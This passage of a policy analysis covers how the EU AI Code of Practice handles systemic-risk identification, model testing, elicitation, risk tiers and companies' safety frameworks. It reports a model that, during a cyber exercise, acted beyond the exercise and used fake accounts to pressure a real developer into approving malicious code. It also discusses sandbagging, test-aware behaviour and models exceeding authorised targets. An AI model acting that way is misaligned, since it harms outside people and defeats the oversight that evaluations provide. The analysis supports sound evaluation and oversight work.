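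The critics' phrase "entirely voluntary" was a slight exaggeration, because the third draft required signatories to add other risks that were reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities. But its drafters also described the other risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", so the critics had good reason to be alarmed.

The drafters had already explained in the third draft that they considered the missing risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection and online platform laws. They had also narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the chairs kept to that reading after the criticism. In a statement accompanying the final chapter, the chairs urged the European Commission to declare that it understood the duties as "only applying to risks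 that are specific to the frontier of capabilities".

The text of the Act favors the drafters' reading. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are part of the definition of the risk itself, not just of the test for which models are covered, and a recital can't override an article. But this reading is awkward for models that the Commission designates because of their reach, since the provider's duties might have little to do with the reason for the designation.

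The appeal to other laws is less convincing. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, argue that model providers are often the only ones who can check and clean the training data. Outsiders found child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B image dataset only because the dataset was open, and most training datasets aren't. The "other parts of the AI Act" also include the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, and the AI Omnibus has since postponed those rules until December 2027.

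The final text partly addresses the critics' objections. It replaces the optional list with the compulsory search, and its sources of risk now include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, welcomed the result in its assessment, *GPAI Code of Practice*, and concluded that the Code no longer treats fundamental rights as secondary.

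That is true of the procedure, but the outcome still depends on the provider. A signatory has to consider discrimination, and may then decide that it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and not assess it further. Civil society groups warned in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that, under the third draft, outside assessors would look only at the risks that providers had identified. The external evaluations that the final Code requires are also largely limited to those risks.

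Existing company policies may not help providers much in identifying risks. ALLAI sees the Code's Frameworks as largely formalising policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. It also finds that emerging practice in AI safety often neglects fundamental rights or approaches them in purely technical terms. A provider that builds its Framework on such a policy would have to do much of the work on other risks from scratch.

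The AI Office can influence which risks signatories identify without rewriting the Code, because they must take into account relevant information that it sends them or publishes. If it released evidence that frontier models discriminate in ways that weaker ones do not, a signatory would find it hard to leave discrimination off its list. The office could go further and list risks in its own guidelines. It raised this option in a note to the second draft of the Code, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for companies that haven't signed. Changing the Code's four mandatory risks would take a formal update, and the European Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years.

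## Testing what a model can and tends to do

After listing risks and scenarios, a provider still needs to know how likely they are. Commitment 3 of the Code requires it to gather evidence on each risk, and the most direct evidence comes from testing the model. These tests, called model evaluations in Measure 3.2, must be at least state of the art and can examine the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, or its effects on people.

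The detailed requirements in Appendix 3 apply to the full assessment that a signatory carries out before release and repeats after major changes. In between, the signatory runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for instance each time training compute passes a certain amount. These lighter tests don't have to meet the Appendix 3 requirements.

Some of the testing has to be open-ended, so that evaluators can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found such behaviour by accident in 2026. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real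 people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. AISI was measuring a capability, and would have missed this propensity if it had recorded only whether the model retrieved the data.

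### Choosing the kind of test

The Code lists possible methods without ranking them. Four of them differ mainly in cost and in how closely they resemble the real harm.

| Method | What the evaluators do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Ask fixed questions and mark the answers | Whether the model, or anyone using it, could act on the knowledge |
| Task-based test | Give the model tools and a job, such as breaking into a test network | Whether a real target would be harder or easier |
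| Red-teaming | Try by any means to get dangerous help or behaviour out of the model | What a different team, or one with more time, would have found |
| Human uplift study | Compare people who have the model's help with people who don't | Whether the volunteers resemble real attackers |

It makes sense to begin by asking the model questions, because this takes little effort. If a model can't answer basic questions about virology, it probably can't guide anyone through making a virus, and the provider may need to do little more work on that scenario. A high score is much less conclusive, since knowing the answers is only one part of building a weapon.

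Cyber offence suits task-based tests because evaluators can build a realistic target, but they have to choose the right size of task. Short hacking exercises "only test specific skills in isolation", according to AISI (quoted in *How good is Mythos?*), whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one range, which it did in at least one of its 10 attempts. That result is more useful than results from isolated exercises for assessing a scenario in which a criminal gang attacks hospitals.

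Evaluators can't let volunteers make a real pathogen, so the evidence on biological weapons is always indirect. Anthropic combined expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests to assess Claude Mythos Preview. Uplift studies suit chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk particularly well, because they measure how much a model's help adds to what people can do without it.

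They are also easy to misread. Suppose 20 volunteers attempt a laboratory protocol with the model's help and another 20 with only a search engine. Eight succeed with the model and four without it. The model has apparently doubled the success rate, but in groups this small, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 15% of the time. A provider could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift, but this would be very weak evidence that the model is safe, because the study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

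### When a result counts as evidence

Appendix 3 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which in the Code means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

A result has internal validity if it is accurate for the test as the evaluators ran it. Software bugs can make a result inaccurate, and so can test questions that appeared in the training data, since the model may remember the answers. Samwald and colleagues suggest remedies such as keeping test data out of training, repeating the test with different prompts and reading the transcripts closely instead of relying on the final score.

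External validity is how well the result predicts what the model does outside the test. For the hospital scenario, the provider should document how its test network differs from a real hospital's. The test makes the attack too easy if no one is defending the network, and too hard if the model has worse tools than the gang would have.

A result is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show this by having an independent party repeat the test, or by securely giving the AI Office what it would need to repeat it.

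Making tests more realistic can also make them riskier. AISI routinely gave models internet access in its cyber tests, which made the conditions more like those of a real attack but also allowed Mythos 5 to reach real people. AISI no longer does this routinely. Its tests are presumably safer now, but evaluators who cut a model off from the internet have to think more carefully about what it would do with a connection.

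### How many attempts are enough

A model that fails all 30 of its attempts to break into a provider's test network may still be able to do it. If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it will fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time.

If the true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the results can't rule out at 95% confidence:

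p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 attempts, this is very close to 3 divided by n.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The acceptable success rate depends on the scenario. A gang that can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt costs a few dollars and nobody notices the failures, 300 test runs may not be enough. Far fewer runs could be enough if every failed attempt would get the gang caught.

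The same arithmetic applies to propensities. If the true rate at which Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of AISI's exercise was 9 in 43, an evaluator who ran the test only five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing no violations. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The improvement is surely real, but GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be almost 6% if the test had 50 cases, or up to about 0.3% if it had 1,000.

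Running the same task more times also doesn't show how a model would do on other tasks. If a model fails 300 times against one hospital's network, its provider has good evidence about that network but less about other hospitals' networks.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

A test can understate what a model can do if the evaluators use the model badly. Appendix 3 therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means technical work to bring out the most a model can do. Evaluators might give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training for the task. They have to match both the attackers in the provider's scenarios and the way people are likely to use the model. If customers will connect the model to a web browser and a code editor, the evaluators should too.

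The software that connects a model to a test can greatly affect its score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model handles unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with one setup and 99% with another, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Only the connecting software differed. If a test of a dangerous capability showed the same gap, a provider that stopped at the lower score would badly underestimate the risk.

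Good elicitation doesn't help if the tasks are too easy. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on general trends and on information from Anthropic. To show that its model is below some level of ability, a provider needs tasks that the model fails even with strong elicitation, and these are getting harder to write.

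Refusals create a different problem. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model in a test of biological knowledge may decline to answer some of the questions. The evaluators then have to decide how to score the refusals. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and refuses to answer the other 30:

| How the evaluators treat the 30 refusals | Score |
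|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45% |
| Leave them out | 64% |
| Count them as successes | 75% |

If the provider has set a risk tier at 60%, this choice decides whether the model has reached it.

OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it measures a model's capabilities. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, the safety document released with the model, it calls the result a "conservative upper bound", as quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes this as a choice between two errors, overestimating a capability and missing it. OpenAI's preference for overestimating seems right when the aim is to decide whether a model is dangerous. It may lead a provider to add safeguards it didn't need, but missing a capability may lead it to release a model without safeguards it did need.

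The method makes models harder to compare. If a new model refuses more often than the previous one, its score rises even if its knowledge hasn't increased. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* attributes the few large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to this adjustment. The score is also an upper bound only on what the model showed in that test. OpenAI uses probes to identify refusals, which may miss deliberately vague answers, and the adjustment can't make up for poor tools or too little computing time.

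Testing a version of the model without refusal training avoids most of the guesswork about what it can do. The Code requires evaluators to have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also test the safeguards, including against deliberate attempts to get round them. The more a provider relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more thorough the testing must be.

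Martino Lena complains that OpenAI did not have to present its scoring rule as a judgement rather than a technical detail. Signatories do have to tell the AI Office how they scored their evaluations, so the office should at least be able to find the choice of rule, but it may not notice how much depends on that choice.

### What public benchmarks leave out

Developers usually publish their models' scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that anyone can use. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities in the Code to check how far such scores can serve as evidence about systemic risk.

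Five of the six benchmarks were chosen from those that leading developers report, and the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is newer and harder. Together they contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by the capabilities and propensities each one tested. The researchers used this sample to compare three AI models and chose the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed well with the experts, to label the whole collection.

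Almost all the questions concerned factual errors, bias or unreliable performance. Only 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities, and only 17 tested chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear ones. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or automate AI research.

Prandi and colleagues then worked out which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the Code's four specified risks:

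| Specified risk | Share of questions testing something relevant |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| CBRN | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 0.4% |

The figure for manipulation is misleadingly high because the team counted every question on factual errors and bias as relevant, and treated a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a factual error. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, directly tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. By that measure, public benchmarks cover manipulation about as poorly as the other three risks.

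The study supports the conclusion that a provider can't meet Measure 3.2 by submitting its ordinary benchmark scores. It doesn't show that developers fail to test for these dangers, because it left out specialised tests, including a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. It also counted questions, which is a poor measure in a field where one good cyber range can be as informative as thousands of quiz questions. Inadequate testing was a concern when the Code came out. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism.

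### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. That assumption has become less safe as models have got better at recognising tests. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so that its capabilities look weaker than they are. It might also hide a bad propensity by behaving unusually well during the test. In either case, the provider would underestimate the risk. The Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk of such deception.

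Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models take account of being tested. An investigator examines a model's internal activity in each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

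Mythos 5.2 would not necessarily misbehave in 43% of cases if it thought no one was watching, since the choice in question might be trivial or the same one it would have made anyway. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader of the audit can't tell how far to discount its results. A provider could get some idea of the effect by running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing what the model does.

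The follow-up to the AISI incident shows that these results are hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Better training would have reduced the risk, but if the models had only become more aware of the test, the same risk would be harder for a provider to detect.

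The same doubt applies to OpenAI's result of zero, because the model may have stayed within its authorised target because it recognised the test. In an update six days after the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and tells readers to consider it alongside the findings on test awareness. Evaluators can look for signs of awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Martino Lena notes that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor and released the model anyway.

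There is less direct evidence of frontier models hiding their abilities. Anthropic argues that strong covert capabilities are unlikely, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and test awareness more common, than the company believes. A signatory in this position has to account for the uncertainty in its test results in the safety margin it uses to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

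### Staff, access and outside evaluators

The Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a team testing for a biological risk needs a biologist as well as skilled programmers. An evaluator might qualify by holding a relevant PhD, having worked in the field for three years or having designed a widely used test.

The team also needs enough access, information, computing power and time. Depending on the test, it may need to see the model's internal activity and written reasoning as well as its answers. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a provider that allows much less should have a reason, and a period of about a week would be hard to justify.

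Providers must usually have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release, as well as testing it themselves. This is separate from any access that outside researchers get after release. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider, and free to reach their own conclusions. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and results without permission, which stops it from learning the questions and training the model to pass.

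A provider doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the provider searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the missing evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

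The exception for providers that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one is understandable, because few organisations can test a frontier model for CBRN risks and keep the results secure. But a provider could also qualify after a half-hearted search, so the AI Office would have to look at when the provider started searching, whom it contacted and what terms it offered.

### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

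On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Financial Times reported that similar organisations in the US did get access, and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) repeated this.

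Anthropic has signed the Code, which generally treats the versions of a model together when assessing risk, including those with few safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is available for general use, except that Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. If Fable 5.1 is on the EU market, Anthropic has to include what Mythos 5.1 can do in its risk assessment, even though Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations.

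The Code requires Anthropic to use qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk, but they don't have to include AISI, and a US body could fill the role as well as a British one. The question is whether the evaluators Anthropic used covered all the risks. Anthropic would struggle to claim the exemption for similarly safe models on cyber offence, because it describes the model's cyber capabilities as the strongest it has released. It would also struggle to argue that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator after declining to use an experienced one that had tested its earlier models.

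METR was one of the outside evaluators, but its work would not be enough by itself. METR (2026) assessed only the model's ability to do AI research and development, which is one possible source of loss of control. METR had access for 10 business days, half the 20 in the Code's example, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR worked unpaid, which helps its independence. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Anthropic would need other evaluators for CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation, and the US organisations may have covered some of those risks.

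A provider should also be careful about what it claims based on such work. When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 later that month, again with 10 business days of access, it stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. In its Mythos 5.2 summary, METR (2026) referred readers to a separate assessment, for which it had much more internal information, for its broader view of how far Anthropic's research had been automated by the company.

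Companies may not be entirely free to choose their evaluators. In late September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The Code has no exception for such a request. A provider could comply with both the request and the Code by using American evaluators or by waiting until the US tests were over, but waiting would delay the release. If it released the model before the tests were over and had no other qualified evaluator for one of the risks, it would have a good explanation for the gap but would still not have met Appendix 3.

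## Estimating risk and deciding whether it is acceptable

Testing gives a provider a rough idea of what its model can do. The provider must then work out how much harm could follow and whether it may go ahead. Under the Code, it models how the harm could come about (Measure 3.3) and estimates the harm's probability and severity (Measure 3.4). It then compares the result with criteria it set beforehand, leaving room for error (Measure 4.1), and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.2).

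### From test results to an estimate

Risk modelling breaks a scenario into the steps that must all happen for anyone to be harmed. In the hospital scenario, the attackers must find a way into the network and then avoid detection long enough to do damage. If, without the model, they would find a way in 5% of the time and avoid detection in 10% of those cases, an attack would succeed 0.5% of the time. If the provider's tests suggest that the model would raise the 5% to 15% without affecting detection, attacks would succeed 1.5% of the time.

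The tests provide evidence only about finding a way into the network. To estimate how often attackers avoid detection, the provider needs other information, such as records of past attacks or interviews with people who defend hospital networks. It also has to correct for flaws in the tests. The 15% may be too high if the test network ran older software than most hospitals do, and too low if the evaluators gave the model poor tools.

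The Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art methods for both risk modelling and risk estimation, but the estimates need not be numerical. A provider may rate a risk "critical", describe it as unlikely but high in impact, or give a percentage range for its probability and a sum in euros for its harm.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert workshop at Oxford, recommends expressing risk in numbers wherever the data allow, as is best practice in nuclear safety and aviation. It considers cyber offence a good candidate because organisations already report many attacks, and because AI will probably cause small harms in weakly defended systems before it causes large ones elsewhere. Loss of control is much harder to quantify because its possible outcomes vary so widely, and damage to fundamental rights may never fit a numerical scale. For such risks, the memo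 suggests defining tiers by how much of a harmful scenario occurs, with the full scenario as the top tier.

Numerical risk estimates can look more precise than they are, but they make it easier to see which assumption matters most. If a risk is only rated "moderate", an official who disagrees has far fewer specific assumptions to challenge.

### A worked example

Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into hospital networks, and each success costs €20 million. The model raises the success rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, as above. These figures are invented, but a provider could lay out a real estimate in the same way:

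| Situation | Successful attacks a year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 5 | None |
| Model without safeguards | 15 | €200 million |
| Safeguards stop 80% of the added successes | 7 | €40 million |
| Safeguards stop 50% of the added successes | 10 | €100 million |

If the provider's limit is €75 million a year, the risk is acceptable only if the safeguards stop at least 62.5% of the added successes.

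Suppose a red team tries 20 attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the safeguards stop 16 of them, or 80%. That is well above the rate the provider needs, but with so few attacks, the true rate could be as low as about 60% (the lower limit at 95% confidence), which would leave €80 million of added harm. If the safeguards stopped 40 of 50 attacks, the observed rate would still be 80%, but the lower limit would rise to about 68%, and the added harm would be at most about €64 million. A provider that applies its limit to these higher estimates of harm would release the model after the larger test but not after the smaller one.

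This is one way to build in a safety margin, which Measure 4.1 requires. The measure doesn't specify the margin's size, but it must allow for weak safeguards, flaws in the assessment (such as poor elicitation), and changes in the source of the risk (such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment).

The example also depends on assumptions unrelated to safeguards. Criminals might make twice as many attempts once attacks become easier, or the model might double their chance of avoiding detection. Either change would mean 30 successful attacks a year, 25 more than without the model, and €500 million of added harm. Safeguards that stop 80% of the added successes would then leave €100 million of added harm, which is over the limit.

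Risks with the same expected harm can also differ in severity. A 1% yearly chance of a €20 billion disaster has an expected harm of €200 million a year, the same as ten attacks a year costing €20 million each. Society can absorb ten such attacks more easily than one disaster, so a provider could reasonably set a stricter limit for the disaster. The Code calls for both probability and severity, so reporting only their product would leave out information the AI Office needs.

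### What a valid risk tier needs

The Code requires a provider to define its risk tiers in terms of what models can do, so the €75 million limit does not count as one. The provider may add estimates of risk, propensities or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

The provider in the example could convert its €75 million limit on added harm into a capability threshold. The added harm reaches that limit when the success rate rises from 0.5% to 0.875%, which happens when the model lets attackers find a way in 8.75% of the time. So the tier could begin where a model gets into about 9% of a set of realistic test networks. Above that level, the provider would release the model only with safeguards proven to be strong.

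METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives examples of measurable tiers. Its tier for cyber offence begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Its tier for AI research begins when a model succeeds half the time at machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or when it more than doubles researchers' speed. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe any of these definitions. They have also become outdated quickly. A signatory that copied the research tier today would probably need a higher one, since even METR's hardest software tasks could not establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities.

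The requirement for an unreached tier means the provider always has another point at which it must stop and think. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its EU Framework, has three tiers for cyber offence. The highest, Tier 3, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It made that finding under its older Preparedness Framework, parts of which it adapted for the EU document (OpenAI, 2026). If "Critical" corresponds to Tier 3, as it seems to, none of the cyber tiers published in May remains unreached, and OpenAI needs a fourth.

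Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks. For any other risk, a provider may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The provider must also justify how its criteria keep the overall risk acceptable, as well as each individual risk. Four risks that are each slightly below their limits could be unacceptable in combination, and the Code gives no method for adding them up.

The Framework must also outline the safeguards each tier will require and include an estimate of when the provider will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. A provider that expects to pass a tier within six months therefore has little excuse for not having the safeguards ready.

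### Deciding whether to go ahead

The rule in Measure 4.2 covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. A company could therefore have to stop training a model, or stop its own staff from using it, before any customer has seen it.

If the risks are unacceptable, or can be foreseen to become so soon, the provider has to act before it proceeds. It may need to hold the model back, restrict who can use it, or withdraw or recall it. After adding safeguards, the provider has to repeat the assessment, because safeguards can change the risk in unexpected ways. For example, a filter that blocks requests about malware may lead attackers to split their requests into harmless-looking pieces.

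OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is narrower for misuse risks such as cyber-attacks. It requires Google to find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further, although Google must still protect the weights. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop its employees from misusing the model. That may be true, but the Code requires Google to show it.

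### The thresholds companies use

Companies' published thresholds differ in scope and precision. The table compares Google's April 2026 version, OpenAI's May 2026 version and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. It also includes xAI's August 2025 framework, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. All four companies have signed the Safety and Security chapter.

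| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons; a higher threshold for novel ones | Three tiers, rising from minor help, through help for novices with known threats, to novel threats or full automation | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale"; a lower level for significant harm | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries |
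| Cyber offence | Not in this policy | Three tiers, up to autonomous attacks on hardened targets | One level, again for harm at severe scale | No numerical limit |
| Loss of control | Ability to sabotage important work unnoticed; automation of AI research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Ability to evade basic oversight; two levels for speeding up or automating AI research | Dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK |
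| Harmful manipulation | Not in this policy | No tier | One exploratory level | No numerical limit |

Anthropic's column needs careful reading because its policy covers only the catastrophic risks the company considers most important and leaves legal duties to other documents. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for a Californian law, has tiers for cyber offence as well as CBRN, sabotage and loss of control.

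OpenAI's missing tier for manipulation is harder to explain. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses this risk better than testing beforehand, and currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three specified risks. It had already moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Monitoring may well be the better safeguard, but the Code allows no alternative to tiers for a specified risk, and it requires an estimate for every risk the provider identifies. Unless the full Framework sent to the AI Office goes further than the public summary, OpenAI appears to fall short of Measures 3.4 and 4.1 on manipulation. Setting a provisional threshold is evidently possible, since Google has done so even though it also regards the research as immature.

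OpenAI does put a figure on severe harm. It counts a risk as systemic if, for example, the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. This sets a minimum size for the harm but no limit on how likely it may be. It also fits the hospital example badly, since ten separate attacks costing €20 million each would not reach the $1 billion threshold.

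xAI's limits are the easiest to check, but they mainly measure behaviour. A model could know exactly how to make a pathogen and still pass by refusing 96% of questions about it. The Code wants tiers defined by capability so that a provider knows what would happen if the refusals failed. The limit is also generous. If the answer rate were just under 1 in 20 and each attempt were independent, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer.

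Google's "severe scale" is much harder to test, because someone has to decide how much harm is severe and how much of it the model would add. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". As a safety margin, its alert thresholds are set slightly below its critical levels and trigger a closer look before a model reaches those levels. OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has done so. This protects better against tests that miss a capability, but Google's method gives the company more time to prepare.

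The thresholds for AI research are more concrete. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation could plausibly explain the increase. A company can check this against its own payroll and output, though people could disagree about what caused a doubling.

### Other companies' models as an excuse

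Whether a model counts as adding harm depends on what the provider compares it with. For help with known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Google defines its misuse levels relative to a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. These fixed baselines stop a company from comparing each new model with last year's and finding almost no difference.

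But at the next stage, when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may still consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. In the hospital example, if a rival's poorly protected model already let criminals succeed 1.5% of the time, a new model of equal ability would add no harm, even without safeguards.

This is a reasonable description of cause and effect, since holding back the new model wouldn't protect any hospitals while criminals could use the rival's. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one effectively sets the limit for the rest, and hospitals still suffer ten extra attacks a year.

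Anthropic also allows the argument, but with more conditions. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

The Code refers to risks "stemming from the model", which suggests that a provider should answer for its own model whatever its rivals do. However, its definitions of CBRN and cyber risk depend on whether a model significantly lowers barriers, which requires comparison with a baseline that the Code doesn't specify. The AI Office could specify one in its guidance. Until it does, the choice of baseline may matter more than the choice of limit.

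Under Measure 4.2, providers must decide only whether a model's risks are acceptable. They can take benefits into account when they set and justify their criteria, but large benefits don't make up for failing those criteria. By contrast, Anthropic explains in its reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and Google may accept weaker protection of a model's weights if the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Caputo and colleagues favour considering benefits, but concede that nobody can yet measure them well enough for a sound comparison.

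### The route for similar models

Appendix 2 of the Code gives lighter treatment to a "similarly safe or safer model", to avoid repeating the whole assessment for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. Whether a model qualifies is judged separately for each systemic risk.

The provider first needs a safe reference model. That model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have gone through the full process with an acceptable result and a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The provider must know the reference model well, and is presumed to if it developed the model itself. There must also be no good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

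The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- nothing known about the new model's design, behaviour, tools or safeguards suggests a material increase in risk.

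The provider of a qualifying model can skip outside evaluation before release, and doesn't have to give evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of the Model Report. These exemptions are sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but they remove most of the chances for an outsider to notice that the provider was wrong.

A provider could misuse the route by choosing convenient benchmarks. If both models score 98% on an easy test, the scores are little help in judging which is more dangerous. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should rule out the easiest ones, but it also allows "light-weight" ones, which may not detect a new ability to carry out long attacks.

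Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the success rate of hospital attacks by 5%, and the provider compares each one only with the model before it. Each increase looks minor, but by the tenth model the rate has risen from 1.5% to 2.4%, and the added harm has almost doubled, from €200 million to about €390 million. It is unclear from the Appendix whether a model that went through the lighter route can serve as the reference for the next. The AI Office could prevent this by expecting providers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested fully.

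If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows that it is dangerous, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time in this field, and the Appendix doesn't require the provider to take the dependent model off the market in the meantime. But the general rule in Measure 4.2 still applies, so a provider that knows the model's risks are unacceptable can't wait six months to act.

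### Whether providers should set their own limits

The main objection to letting companies set their own limits is that they have a conflict of interest. In the example, the company that chose €75 million earns money if its model passes, while the hospitals have no say. CSET reported that almost no frontier companies had defined acceptable risk thresholds when the Code came out, which left them free to decide what was acceptable at the moment of release.

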